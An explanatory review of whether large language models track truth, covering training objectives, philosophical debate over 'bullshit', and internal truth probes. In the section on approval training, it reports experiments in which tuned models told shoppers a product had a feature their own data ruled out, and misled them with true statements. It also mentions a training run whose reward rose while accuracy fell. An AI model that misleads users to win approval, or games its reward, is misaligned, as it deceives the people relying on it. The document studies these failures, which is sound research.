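# Whether large language models predict plausible text or track truth, and what this means for their use in research

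## What language models are trained to do

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, or a scientific article followed by a request for a summary, it produces the words that come next, using statistical patterns learned from an enormous quantity of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on these models. Researchers use them to summarize papers, search literatures, draft manuscripts and write code, so it matters whether training rewards statements for being true or for sounding right in context. What training rewards depends on the stage. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model only to predict text. They then train it further in several ways, together called post-training, that reward quite different things.

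### Tokens and the pretraining loss

Models read and write text in tokens. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of a word or a punctuation mark. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that 1,000 English words take about 1,300 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) gives its size as 50,257 for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and more than 200,000 for some current models. For any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, which is called next-token prediction. To write an answer, the software picks one token according to those probabilities (usually a likely one, but not always the most likely), adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. It stops when the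 model produces a token that marks the end.

A model learns to assign good probabilities through pretraining. The training software takes existing text, hides the next token, and has the model assign a probability to each token that could come next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An optimization procedure then adjusts the model's billions of parameters slightly to lower the loss, and the process repeats on more text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the text used for one model, Claude Opus 5, at more than 10 trillion tokens.

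For example, a collection of text might contain 100 passages beginning "The capital of Australia is", of which 95 continue with "Canberra" and 5, mistakenly, with "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.95 and Sydney 0.05 has a loss of 0.05 on each correct passage and 3.00 on each mistaken one, or 0.199 on average (with natural logarithms). A model that gives the two cities equal probabilities has a much higher average loss, 0.693. Raising the probability of Canberra to 0.99 also increases the average loss, to 0.240, because the loss on each of the five mistaken passages rises to 4.61. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions found in the text, including the errors.

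Nothing in this calculation refers to Australia. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in pretraining have no "true/false" labels. The model receives only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution.

### Where prediction needs facts and where it does not

Even so, the most likely continuation in the example is the true one, and this is usually so for facts that many people write down. To predict the word after "the capital of Australia is", the model has to store the association, because style alone doesn't reveal the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that language models make few mistakes about country capitals, all of which appear repeatedly in the training text.

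Training a model to predict text can produce more than a store of associations. Pietsch argues that a model exposed to enough varied text has to learn which earlier words affect what follows, and that in a well-chosen body of text this structure corresponds to relationships in the world. Two experiments described in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* give this idea some support but also show its limits. Charles Jin, at MIT, trained a language model on small programs that steer a simulated robot, together with the programs' inputs and outputs. Early in training it produced random instructions. By the midpoint its programs were grammatical but still failed, and about three-quarters of the way through it was writing correct programs for more than 90% of requests. Keyon Vafa of Harvard and coworkers trained a model on New York taxi journeys. It gave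 usable routes, but the street map they reconstructed from its internal state contained flyovers and connections that do not exist. This partly false map of Manhattan was good enough for predicting ordinary journeys, but when a request included closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes.

The difference between plausibility and truth is clearest for facts that follow no pattern, such as a private person's birthday. A model can easily learn that a birthday consists of a day and a month, but if the date is absent from the training text, the right date seems no more plausible than the 364 wrong ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. They also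 prove that pretraining produces errors of this kind even when the training text contains no errors. Plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence are called hallucinations.

Common myths are a worse case because the training text itself is misleading. If most passages about a supposed historical fact repeat the same mistake, a model that gets better at predicting those passages becomes more likely to repeat it too. More training of the same kind on the same text would not fix this.

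A citation has a rigid format (surnames, year, title, journal, pages), and a model can fill every slot with something likely whether or not the article exists. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and all three were wrong. The universities they named included Harvard and MIT, but the degree was from Carnegie Mellon. Invented references are not an unavoidable result of pretraining, however. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training text, and it gives references to publications as an example. This finding applies to much-cited articles, but it may not apply to the obscure ones that a good deal of research depends on.

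### Calibration and abstention

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. A language model is well calibrated if the probabilities it states or implies match how often its claims are right. As the Canberra example shows, the pretraining loss pushes a model toward calibration, because training is incomplete if scaling some of the probabilities up or down would lower the loss. But the loss measures fit to the text, so a model that matches the text will be roughly calibrated about the facts where the text is mostly right, but not where a myth dominates.

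Calibration also differs from accuracy. A model with no information about a person's birthday that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, but any date it names will nearly always be wrong. Later training can also worsen calibration. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training described below. In the results, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model's probabilities match its rate of correct answers well, but the later model's do not.

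In the birthday case, a user would want the model to abstain, which means declining to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know", or asking for more context. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Measured by accuracy alone, o4-mini did slightly better, but as OpenAI noted when it published the figures, it made far more errors.

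Models that recall many facts are not necessarily good at abstaining when they don't know an answer. In mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best factual recall of any model on AA-Omniscience, a test across 41 topics in which models must answer without looking anything up, but it ranked 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it did not know the right one, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter report on the model's release. The next generation did not clearly improve on this. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Its net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones with abstentions counted as zero, was 0.57, which was slightly below its predecessor's but within the margin of error.

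### Training for approval

A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to question because it treats the prompt as the start of a document and may keep going after it has given the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties.

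Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers start with instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of good responses so that it learns the format of answering. They then usually train it on human preferences, in steps that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The model writes several responses to the same request, and people rank them or pick the better of two. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. A standard version scores each response and converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first response is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a one-point lead means about 73%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for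 drifting too far from where it started. In production, the cycle repeats as new judgments come in. Some of the judges are now AI models, which are cheaper than people but can pass on their own biases. Anthropic still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks.

In preference training, the reward is predicted approval from human raters. Approval and truth overlap when raters know the subject or check the claims, and studies that Kalai and colleagues cite found that this training reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But a rater who compares two summaries of an article without having read it can only reward the one that seems better. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The training also contributes to models' tendency to agree with the user,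 discussed below.

### Training on answers that a program can check

For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks each answer. The optimization stays the same, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a short rule for a set of school mathematics problems, which extracts the final number from the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals the known solution and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs tests. Google's AlphaProof trained on mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which software can check whether a proof is valid. Lean rejected the faulty attempts, and the system kept trying until one passed, according to Communications of the ACM.

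This is the part of training that rewards truth directly, since a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. But it rewards only what the check measures. A rule that compares final numbers will pass a correct result reached by bad reasoning, and tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Scoring answers as 1 or 0 also gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. A more elaborate formula can end up rewarding something other than what it was meant to. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, mentions one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. No program can check most of what researchers ask about a literature, such as whether a set of studies supports a conclusion, so developers have to rely on human or AI judges, or on questions narrow enough to have a known answer.

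### Reasoning, retrieval and tools

Training against verifiers has encouraged models to reason step by step, writing out intermediate work before the final answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict what comes next. This can help with tasks such as counting letters. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, probably because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out, went through it letter by letter and arrived at 1. Written-out reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can reason fluently from a false premise.

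In retrieval, software fetches documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model, which can then answer from them instead of from what its parameters retain. Other tools let a model run code or read files. Sharpton and colleagues note that such tools are commonly on by default in the assistants most researchers use, and that a model with web search can look up a reference it would otherwise have had to predict. They add that the model can still misread what it finds. The search may also return the wrong passage, because retrieval systems commonly pick documents by numerical similarity, and several passages can be close together on that measure.

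Retrieval and tools give a model access to evidence, but they do not in themselves reward it for sticking to that evidence. Whether it has learned to do so depends on whether its training rewarded correct answers drawn from documents or merely answers that raters liked.

"Next-token predictor" accurately describes how a current assistant produces text, but not everything it was trained to do. In *LLM Hallucinations*, published in Communications of the ACM, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute says of language models that there is "no absolute requirement for them to be factual". This is true of pretraining, and of preference training where raters cannot check the answers, but not of training that rewards only correct sums. Pretraining still affects the assistant's behavior after later training. *Embers of autoregression*, a 2024 study of how the prediction task shapes what models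 do, predicted that the probability of a text would affect a model's performance even on tasks where it should be irrelevant, such as reversing a list, and its tests supported this.

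## Are language models indifferent to truth?

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, published "ChatGPT is bullshit". They used "bullshit" in the technical sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it in a 1986 essay. In their view, calling a model's false statements lies or hallucinations assumes that the model has some concern with the truth. They argue that it has none, even when its statements are true.

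### Frankfurt's concept of bullshit

Frankfurt's bullshitter picks his words for the impression they make and doesn't care whether they are true. A liar, by contrast, needs a view about what is true, because he has to steer his listener away from it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's description of a speaker whose intention is "neither to report the truth nor to conceal it". Such a speaker conceals his lack of interest in the truth. Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because a liar at least pays attention to the truth.

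Fisher (2024), in an article on whether language models bullshit, gives Frankfurt's account as four conditions. The bullshitter doesn't care whether what she says is true, doesn't care what her audience believes, intends to deceive the audience into thinking that she isn't bullshitting, and isn't lying. Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. The real reason may be the town's rich natural resources, but he neither knows nor cares. He also doesn't mind whether he convinces anyone, as long as they think he is sincere.

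Hicks and colleagues noticed that some of Frankfurt's own examples do not meet the condition about deceiving. Fania Pascal, who was unwell, told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She almost certainly did not mean to deceive him about how much she knew of such dogs. Hicks and colleagues therefore define bullshit in general as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, and soft bullshit otherwise.

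### The case against ChatGPT

Their argument has three premises:

1. An utterance is bullshit if whoever produces it is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. Developers design language models to produce text that reads as if a person had written it, by estimating likely continuations. They do not design them to convey truths.
3. A system with that design is indifferent to whether its output is true.

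If all three premises hold, the output of language models is at least soft bullshit. The authors argue that the last premise holds whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, then trivially it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, which is meant to produce convincing text.

The article answers two objections. The first is that models are right far more often than chance. The article replies that good human bullshitters are too, because some truth makes bullshit more convincing. The second is that rocks have no concern for truth either, yet nobody calls them bullshitters. The article replies that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences that look like assertions, and that its designers built it to do so.

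"ChatGPT is bullshit" is more tentative about hard bullshit. It argues that training resembles artificial selection, which can give a thing a function. If ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, and if such a function counts as an intention, then ChatGPT intends to pass for a conversational partner with beliefs and an agenda. The paper admits that this argument depends on controversial views about mind and meaning.

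Hicks and colleagues care about the word "hallucination" because it suggests remedies. If a model hallucinated its sources, connecting it to real ones should help. But when researchers connected ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers to mathematical and factual questions, it improved only moderately. Hicks and colleagues think this is because the model writes its queries to the program the way it writes everything else, by estimating what such a query usually looks like.

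### From the objective to the product

Premise 2 is a fair description of pretraining. The step to premise 3 is less secure, because an objective can leave out something on which the finished product nevertheless depends. Natural selection rewards offspring and contains no term for accurate eyesight, yet a hawk's eyes respond to where the mouse is. The same goes for pretraining and the capital of Australia. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, cites a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when experimenters altered that representation its predictions changed. (The next section looks for similar internal signals of truth.)

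Hicks and colleagues could answer that this only makes the model an accurate bullshitter. But the comparison with people is weakest here. Fisher's politician would pay the same compliment in any town, whereas a model's answer about Australia would be different if Australia had put its parliament in another city, because the training text would have been different. The answer therefore depends on the fact, even though the training objective doesn't include it.

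*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) instead attributes this indifference to training on human approval. For example, a model with no access to shipping records may tell someone that a package will arrive within three to five business days. DeVilling argues that raters prefer complete and confident answers to "I don't know", so training rewards answers that appear knowledgeable, whether or not they are true. He calls this structural indifference. The claim is too strong in general, but it fits cases where raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one.

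*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) set up that situation in an experiment. A shopper asks an assistant for a product with a certain feature. The shopper can see only the prices, while the assistant may have a table of each product's features. The experiment used 1,200 such scenarios, each in three versions. The table showed that the cheapest item had the feature in one version, showed that the item lacked it in another, and left the matter open in the third. The experiment compared two small Llama models before and after training for the user's immediate satisfaction. Another language model classified what each answer claimed. For Llama-3-8b, the share of answers claiming that the feature was present changed as follows.

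| What the assistant's information showed | Before approval training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between the facts and the claims, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Satisfaction rose, with more than 80% of responses now receiving the top rating. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, became more common, and the estimated harm it did to the shopper's decision nearly doubled.

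Liang and colleagues also tried to measure indifference directly. They asked the model multiple-choice questions and took the probability p that it gave to a statement's being true as its internal belief. They then recorded whether it claimed that the statement was true. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the two:

r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs for statements the model calls true and false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it calls true. Suppose a model calls half the statements true, with average beliefs of 0.8 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Then r is 0.83 and the index is 0.17. If the averages were 0.6 and 0.5, the index would be 0.83, because the claims would depend little on the beliefs. A consistent liar gets a low score, as Frankfurt's distinction requires,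 because his claims reliably oppose his beliefs. Approval training raised the index by 0.285, and the beliefs deteriorated much less than the reporting of them.

The models were small and the reward was close to the worst one could choose, so the figures do not measure the size of the effect in a current assistant. They are still evidence against inferring indifference from the way a model produces text. Both versions of Llama generated one token at a time, and before the approval training the model's claims followed the facts fairly well.

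The index has its own limitation, because it records a claim only as "true" or "false", without a degree of confidence. DeVilling describes a model that is 70% confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly, the user cannot tell that each one is uncertain.

### Rewards for correct answers

Premise 2 does not describe training with a verifier, which rewards only the answers that pass its check. Hicks and colleagues had heard that OpenAI planned to train models in step-by-step reasoning. They doubted that this would wholly solve the problem, and questioned whether the result would still be a large language model "rather than some broader form of AI". If a model trained on checked answers is no longer a language model in the relevant sense, it is not a counterexample to the premise, but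 the argument also does not apply to many of the assistants that researchers now use.

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan made a similar objection in a 2025 reply in *Ethics and Information Technology* (summarized in Wyatt's *Output first*). They point out that models tuned for correctness seem to track it, so calling them wholly indifferent to truth is misleading. How far this objection applies depends on what the verifier covered. The same assistant may have learned arithmetic from a program that checked every answer, and learned to discuss a disputed body of trials from raters who had not read them. A single answer to whether such a system is indifferent to truth would average over very different cases unless the question named a subject.

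### Does the charge need a speaker?

Fisher thinks that even calling a language model's output soft bullshit assumes too much, because it assumes that the model says something. On the usual account, saying something requires the right intentions. The wind in the trees doesn't say "shhh", and stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" don't greet anyone. If a language model has no intentions, it says nothing, and so cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Premise 1 would then not apply to it.

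Fisher avoids this problem by defining bullshitting by a procedure instead of an attitude. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed whether that content is true or false. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT said it happened in the summer of 1992 and included details such as a garden party, photographers and a good-natured smile. In November it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. Fisher first guessed that ChatGPT had begun to check its output, but other users could still get invented accounts from the same or similar prompts.

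By her definition, a model stops bullshitting once its software checks the output against outside sources before releasing it, or retrieves the answer from them. The output can still be false and the sources poor, just as a person can believe a bad newspaper without being a bullshitter. This is consistent, but it means that a careless check against a poor website would be enough, and such a check wouldn't help a researcher decide whether to rely on the answer.

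Gunkel and Coghlan would judge a model's output rather than the process that produces it. They object that comparing a model to a human bullshitter anthropomorphizes it, because the human could care about truth and doesn't, while it is doubtful that a model could care at all. They also object that Hicks and colleagues have to count every output as bullshit. Wyatt illustrates the second objection with two cases. ChatGPT gave him a list of five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. Claude read a draft of his article and found flaws in the argument that he had missed. It would be odd to call both outputs bullshit. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

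Defining bullshit by features of the output matches ordinary usage, and it allows text that tracks the truth to be bullshit. In an example Wyatt takes from the philosopher Florian Cova, a French restaurant serves sardines in oil as "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The name depends on what is on the plate but is still bullshit. However, this definition only helps someone who has already inspected the output. Wyatt had to search for the five articles to find out that they did not exist. A researcher with two hundred references wants to know something about the process that produced them before checking each one.

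Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, complains that Fisher, Gunkel and Coghlan, and others never fully answer the Frankfurtian critique on its own terms. He argues that the critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims, and that a better account of language models starts from theories of what artifacts are for. He also presents evidence that the critique's rhetoric is counterproductive in education. In a shorter piece, *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, he asks for concepts aimed at particular kinds of bad output or use instead of a blanket moral judgment. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, go further and ask what would be lost by giving up mental metaphors for these errors altogether.

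Hicks and colleagues restated their case for general readers in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* (Scientific American, July 2024), which appeared before these replies and so doesn't answer them. Their original article contains a partial answer to Fisher, which is that the people who make and use the program have intentions, whether or not the program does. A student who hands in a generated essay without caring whether it is right is a bullshitter by any definition, but this gives little reason to make the same charge against a researcher who uses the same program and checks its output.

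### Nozick's test, and a fact that changes

We can ask whether a model's claims depend on the facts without asking what the model cares about. Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), made this kind of dependence a condition of knowledge. On his account, a person's true belief counts as knowledge only if, using the same method of forming the belief, she would not believe it if it were false and would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. To apply the test to a model, we can replace "believe" with "state".

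Suppose a journal publishes an article in 2024, a developer finishes training a model in March 2026, and the journal retracts the article in June. In July a researcher asks the model, with search turned off, whether the article still stands, and the model wrongly answers that it does. The same answer would have been true in May, but it would still have failed Nozick's test, because the model would have given it even if the journal had retracted the article in April.

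With search turned on, the answer can pass. If the journal has issued a retraction, the search finds the notice and the model reports it. If there is no retraction, the model reports that the article stands. But every step has to work. Reynolds notes that retrieval can return the wrong passage. It can also appear to work but fail because the index is out of date, or because the software has cut a document so that only half of the record reaches the model.

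The test is ambiguous for older facts, such as Canberra being the capital of Australia. If "the method" includes training, the model's answer tracks the truth, since a different capital would have produced different text and a different model. If "the method" means only the finished model with its parameters fixed, the answer does not track the truth, since nothing that happens in Australia now can change those parameters.

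### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known illustration of the problem in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages by underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It cannot observe either island, but it learns to predict the messages well enough to try impersonating one of the correspondents. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus has access only to linguistic form, so its replies remain disconnected from what the islanders are talking about. They conclude that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

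Their argument was about meaning, and several philosophers have contested its conclusion. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen hold that words refer to things through their history of use. They imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory-deprivation chamber with a text screen, and argue that his words still refer to things outside it. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a position in between, arguing that a model does not connect its symbols to the world but gets around the problem by using text that people have already connected to it.

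Their formal definition uses the human record as the standard. For a user's situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of propositions that a suitably idealized person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) the set that a reader would draw from the model's output. The model is sound in that situation if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), and any proposition in P_AI(h) but not in P_human(h) is a hallucination. This report uses "hallucination" differently, because under their definition a model can repeat an error in the record and still count as sound.

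Who is right about meaning matters little for truth-tracking. Suppose a storm wrecks a boat on one island and nobody mentions it. The octopus's next message about the boat will be wrong whether or not its word "boat" refers to anything, and Izzy would make the same mistake.

### Reynolds: inherited and live correction

Reynolds, a linguist writing in August 2026, argues that a system's words may have content even if the system has no means of discovering and repairing a new mistake. He calls an output answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. For example, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is strongly answerable when it comes from a calibrated instrument with logs and standards that would expose an error, but weakly answerable when a model produces it because reports of that type tend to contain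 numbers like that.

Answerability can be inherited or live. People wrote much of the training text after looking, measuring, arguing and correcting one another, and a model's output can carry the effects of those corrections. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It requires that the corrections were aimed at the facts and that their effects survived the selection of text and the training. A model trained on dense propaganda also inherits a practice with strong corrective pressures, but those pressures pushed the text toward what persuaded people or suited the party. Live answerability requires a way for a new mismatch with the facts to affect the output now. One half of the Canberra puzzle involves derivative answerability and the other involves live answerability, and the retraction in June can affect the output only by a live route.

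Corrective control is more demanding than either. A system has it when it can detect a fresh error and repair it, which takes five things together:

- **Target access:** changes in the relevant facts reach the system by a working route.
- **Detectability:** the system can register a mismatch against some standard that it can consult.
- **Independence:** the check does not merely reproduce the error of whatever produced the claim.
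- **Attribution:** the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
- **Effective uptake:** the system can make a correction that moves the output closer to the facts, and make it in time.

A thermometer with a separate drift monitor has the first four if the monitor raises a correct alarm. If everyone ignores every alarm, it lacks the last, so it has no corrective control.

Reynolds contrasts a citation with a piece of code. A model that writes a citation from textual pattern alone is imitating the form of a citation. The reference may be correct, but nothing in the process would have stopped the model if the article did not exist. When a model writes a function, runs it, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line, the result of the run changes the output. A model that writes code without running it has no such check, even if the code happens to work. The difference therefore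 depends on whether the result of a check can change the output, not on whether the model is writing code or citing literature. A citation gets the same kind of check if the model can query a library catalogue and is told to withdraw any reference it cannot find there.

This is also why Reynolds ascribes truth-tracking to what he calls the arrangement, meaning the model together with whatever prompts, records, tools, checkers and human reviewers are active for a given task. In the retraction case the model is the same with search on and search off, and only one of the two arrangements can get the answer right for the right reason. The boundary is causal. A reviewer who can still block or revise the output belongs to the arrangement. The rest of science does not, or every chatbot would get credit for all the laboratories in the world. (Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick,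 for patterned support that makes success likely in nearby cases as well.)

On this account, the training process can have corrective control over the targets that a verifier covers while the verifier is running. After training ends, the model has only what it inherited from that process. As Reynolds notes, a model that learned arithmetic against a checker still can't confirm whether today's figure is right. Approval training also corrects the model, but toward what raters approve of, which the model may come to track very accurately. A user's correction in a chat usually lasts for that conversation, unless the software saves it and loads it into later ones.

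Reynolds presents this as a rival to the charge that language models produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, meaning that they are indifferent to the facts. In his view, the problem is that they have no access to the facts. If he is right, retrieval should help with medical questions that guidelines answer, and help much less with questions that need a current measurement of a particular patient. A measuring tool should help mainly with the second kind. If retrieval alone improved answers to both kinds equally, that would count against his view.

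### Objections to Reynolds's account

A simpler theory, that a tool helps when it supplies information the task needs, predicts the same pattern without referring to routes. Reynolds concedes that the medical comparison cannot separate the two theories, and that "information available" could be defined loosely enough to fit any result after the fact. He proposes a better test, which compares two checkers that have the same information and are equally accurate on their own, but only one of which tends to repeat the errors of the model it checks. He predicts that the other will be more useful, which a simple count of the information supplied would not predict. So far he has specified such comparisons and tried the analysis on simulated data, which cannot show which theory is right because he stipulated how the data arise. Real results are still needed to support the claim that his full scheme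 predicts better than a simpler one, though the distinction between inherited and live correction does not depend on them.

It is also hard to decide how to describe the arrangement. The same assistant can be described as "a system that answers medical questions" or "a system that answers from retrieved guidelines", and its record under one description may not predict its performance under the other well. Philosophers call this the generality problem, a term from the debate over whether beliefs are justified by the reliability of the processes that produce them. Reynolds proposes choosing the description in advance, based on the system's architecture and history, and abandoning it if it fails to predict new cases. This is hard to do with a commercial product, because the provider may not disclose which documents the search returned or whether a checker ran.

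The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues tested raises a problem for the contrast with Frankfurt. In some scenarios, the information the experimenters gave the model showed that the product lacked the feature. After approval training, the model still claimed in 67.9% of those cases that the feature was present. Reynolds can classify this as a failure of effective uptake. But the fault lay in what training had disposed the model to do with a fact it already had, which is close to the original charge of indifference. A search tool would not have fixed this, but an independent checker with the same product table and the power to block the answer could have.

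## Do models represent truth internally?

After approval training, the shopping assistant often said a product had a feature that its own product table ruled out. Anyone with a model's parameters can record the numbers it computes as it processes text and look for a sign that such a claim is false. Researchers do this with truth probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect from those numbers whether a statement is true.

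### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The procedure that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed is typical:

1. Collect statements whose truth is known. Their simplest set has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.
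2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer for the final token, the period, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. Fit a classifier to 1,116 of the statements. It learns one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers.
4. Test the classifier on the other 478 statements, and then on statements of different kinds.

If h is the list of activations (after subtracting their average over the training statements) and w is the list of weights, the probe's estimate that the statement is true is

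p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h))

Suppose each token had only two activations and the weights were 2 and −1. A statement with activations 0.8 and 0.3 would have w·h = 1.3 and p = 0.79, and one with activations −0.5 and 0.4 would have w·h = −1.4 and p = 0.20. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which is why researchers use the term "truth directions".

The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. A score near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but ranks the false ones above the true ones.

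### What a successful probe would show

A probe's high score on new statements shows that the activations contain something that correlates with the labels, but not that the model uses this information when it writes. The correlation could also come from something other than truth. True sentences about cities are usually more likely as text than false ones, and more people believe them. A probe that detected either property would do well on the Paris statements, so a good test needs statements whose truth doesn't match how likely or widely believed they are.

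In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether a probe trained on likelihood could also separate true statements from false ones, using models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family. They trained the probe on passages that made no factual claim and ended with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. It did well on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on some sets where the two diverge. Negated sentences are the clearest case, since the model rates France as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false.

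Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better. In the two larger models, a probe trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified the Spanish statements with more than 95% accuracy.

Marks and Tegmark also altered a model's activations while it was judging statements. They added a truth direction learned from sentences about cities to the activations for false statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this closed 85% of the gap between its verdicts on false and true statements. But a direction learned from the merely likely text closed 70% of the gap, a result they could not fully explain. The evidence that the signal goes beyond likelihood therefore comes mainly from the transfer tests.

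The experiments used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish truth from common belief. Distinguishing the two would require statements that most people get wrong.

### Why prediction could produce a truth signal

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give one explanation of why a model trained only to predict text would have an internal signal for truth. They suppose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that distinguishes true passages from false ones can then predict the next claim better, which lowers its loss.

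They tested the idea on a one-layer model and sequences of four items, consisting of a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. If there are very many possible attributes, a model that can tell the two kinds of sequence apart lowers its average loss on the last item by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

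bits. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are false, but only about 0.08 bits when 1% are. Even at 1% the model developed the signal. It memorized the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches of training data, and a linear separation between true and false sequences appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, behaved as this account predicts. After two false sentences, the probability it gave to the correct answer in the next sentence was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Pushing its activations along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again.

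The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that both events in a pair were labeled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But an event was labeled false when the article presented it as not having happened, and the article may be right about that.

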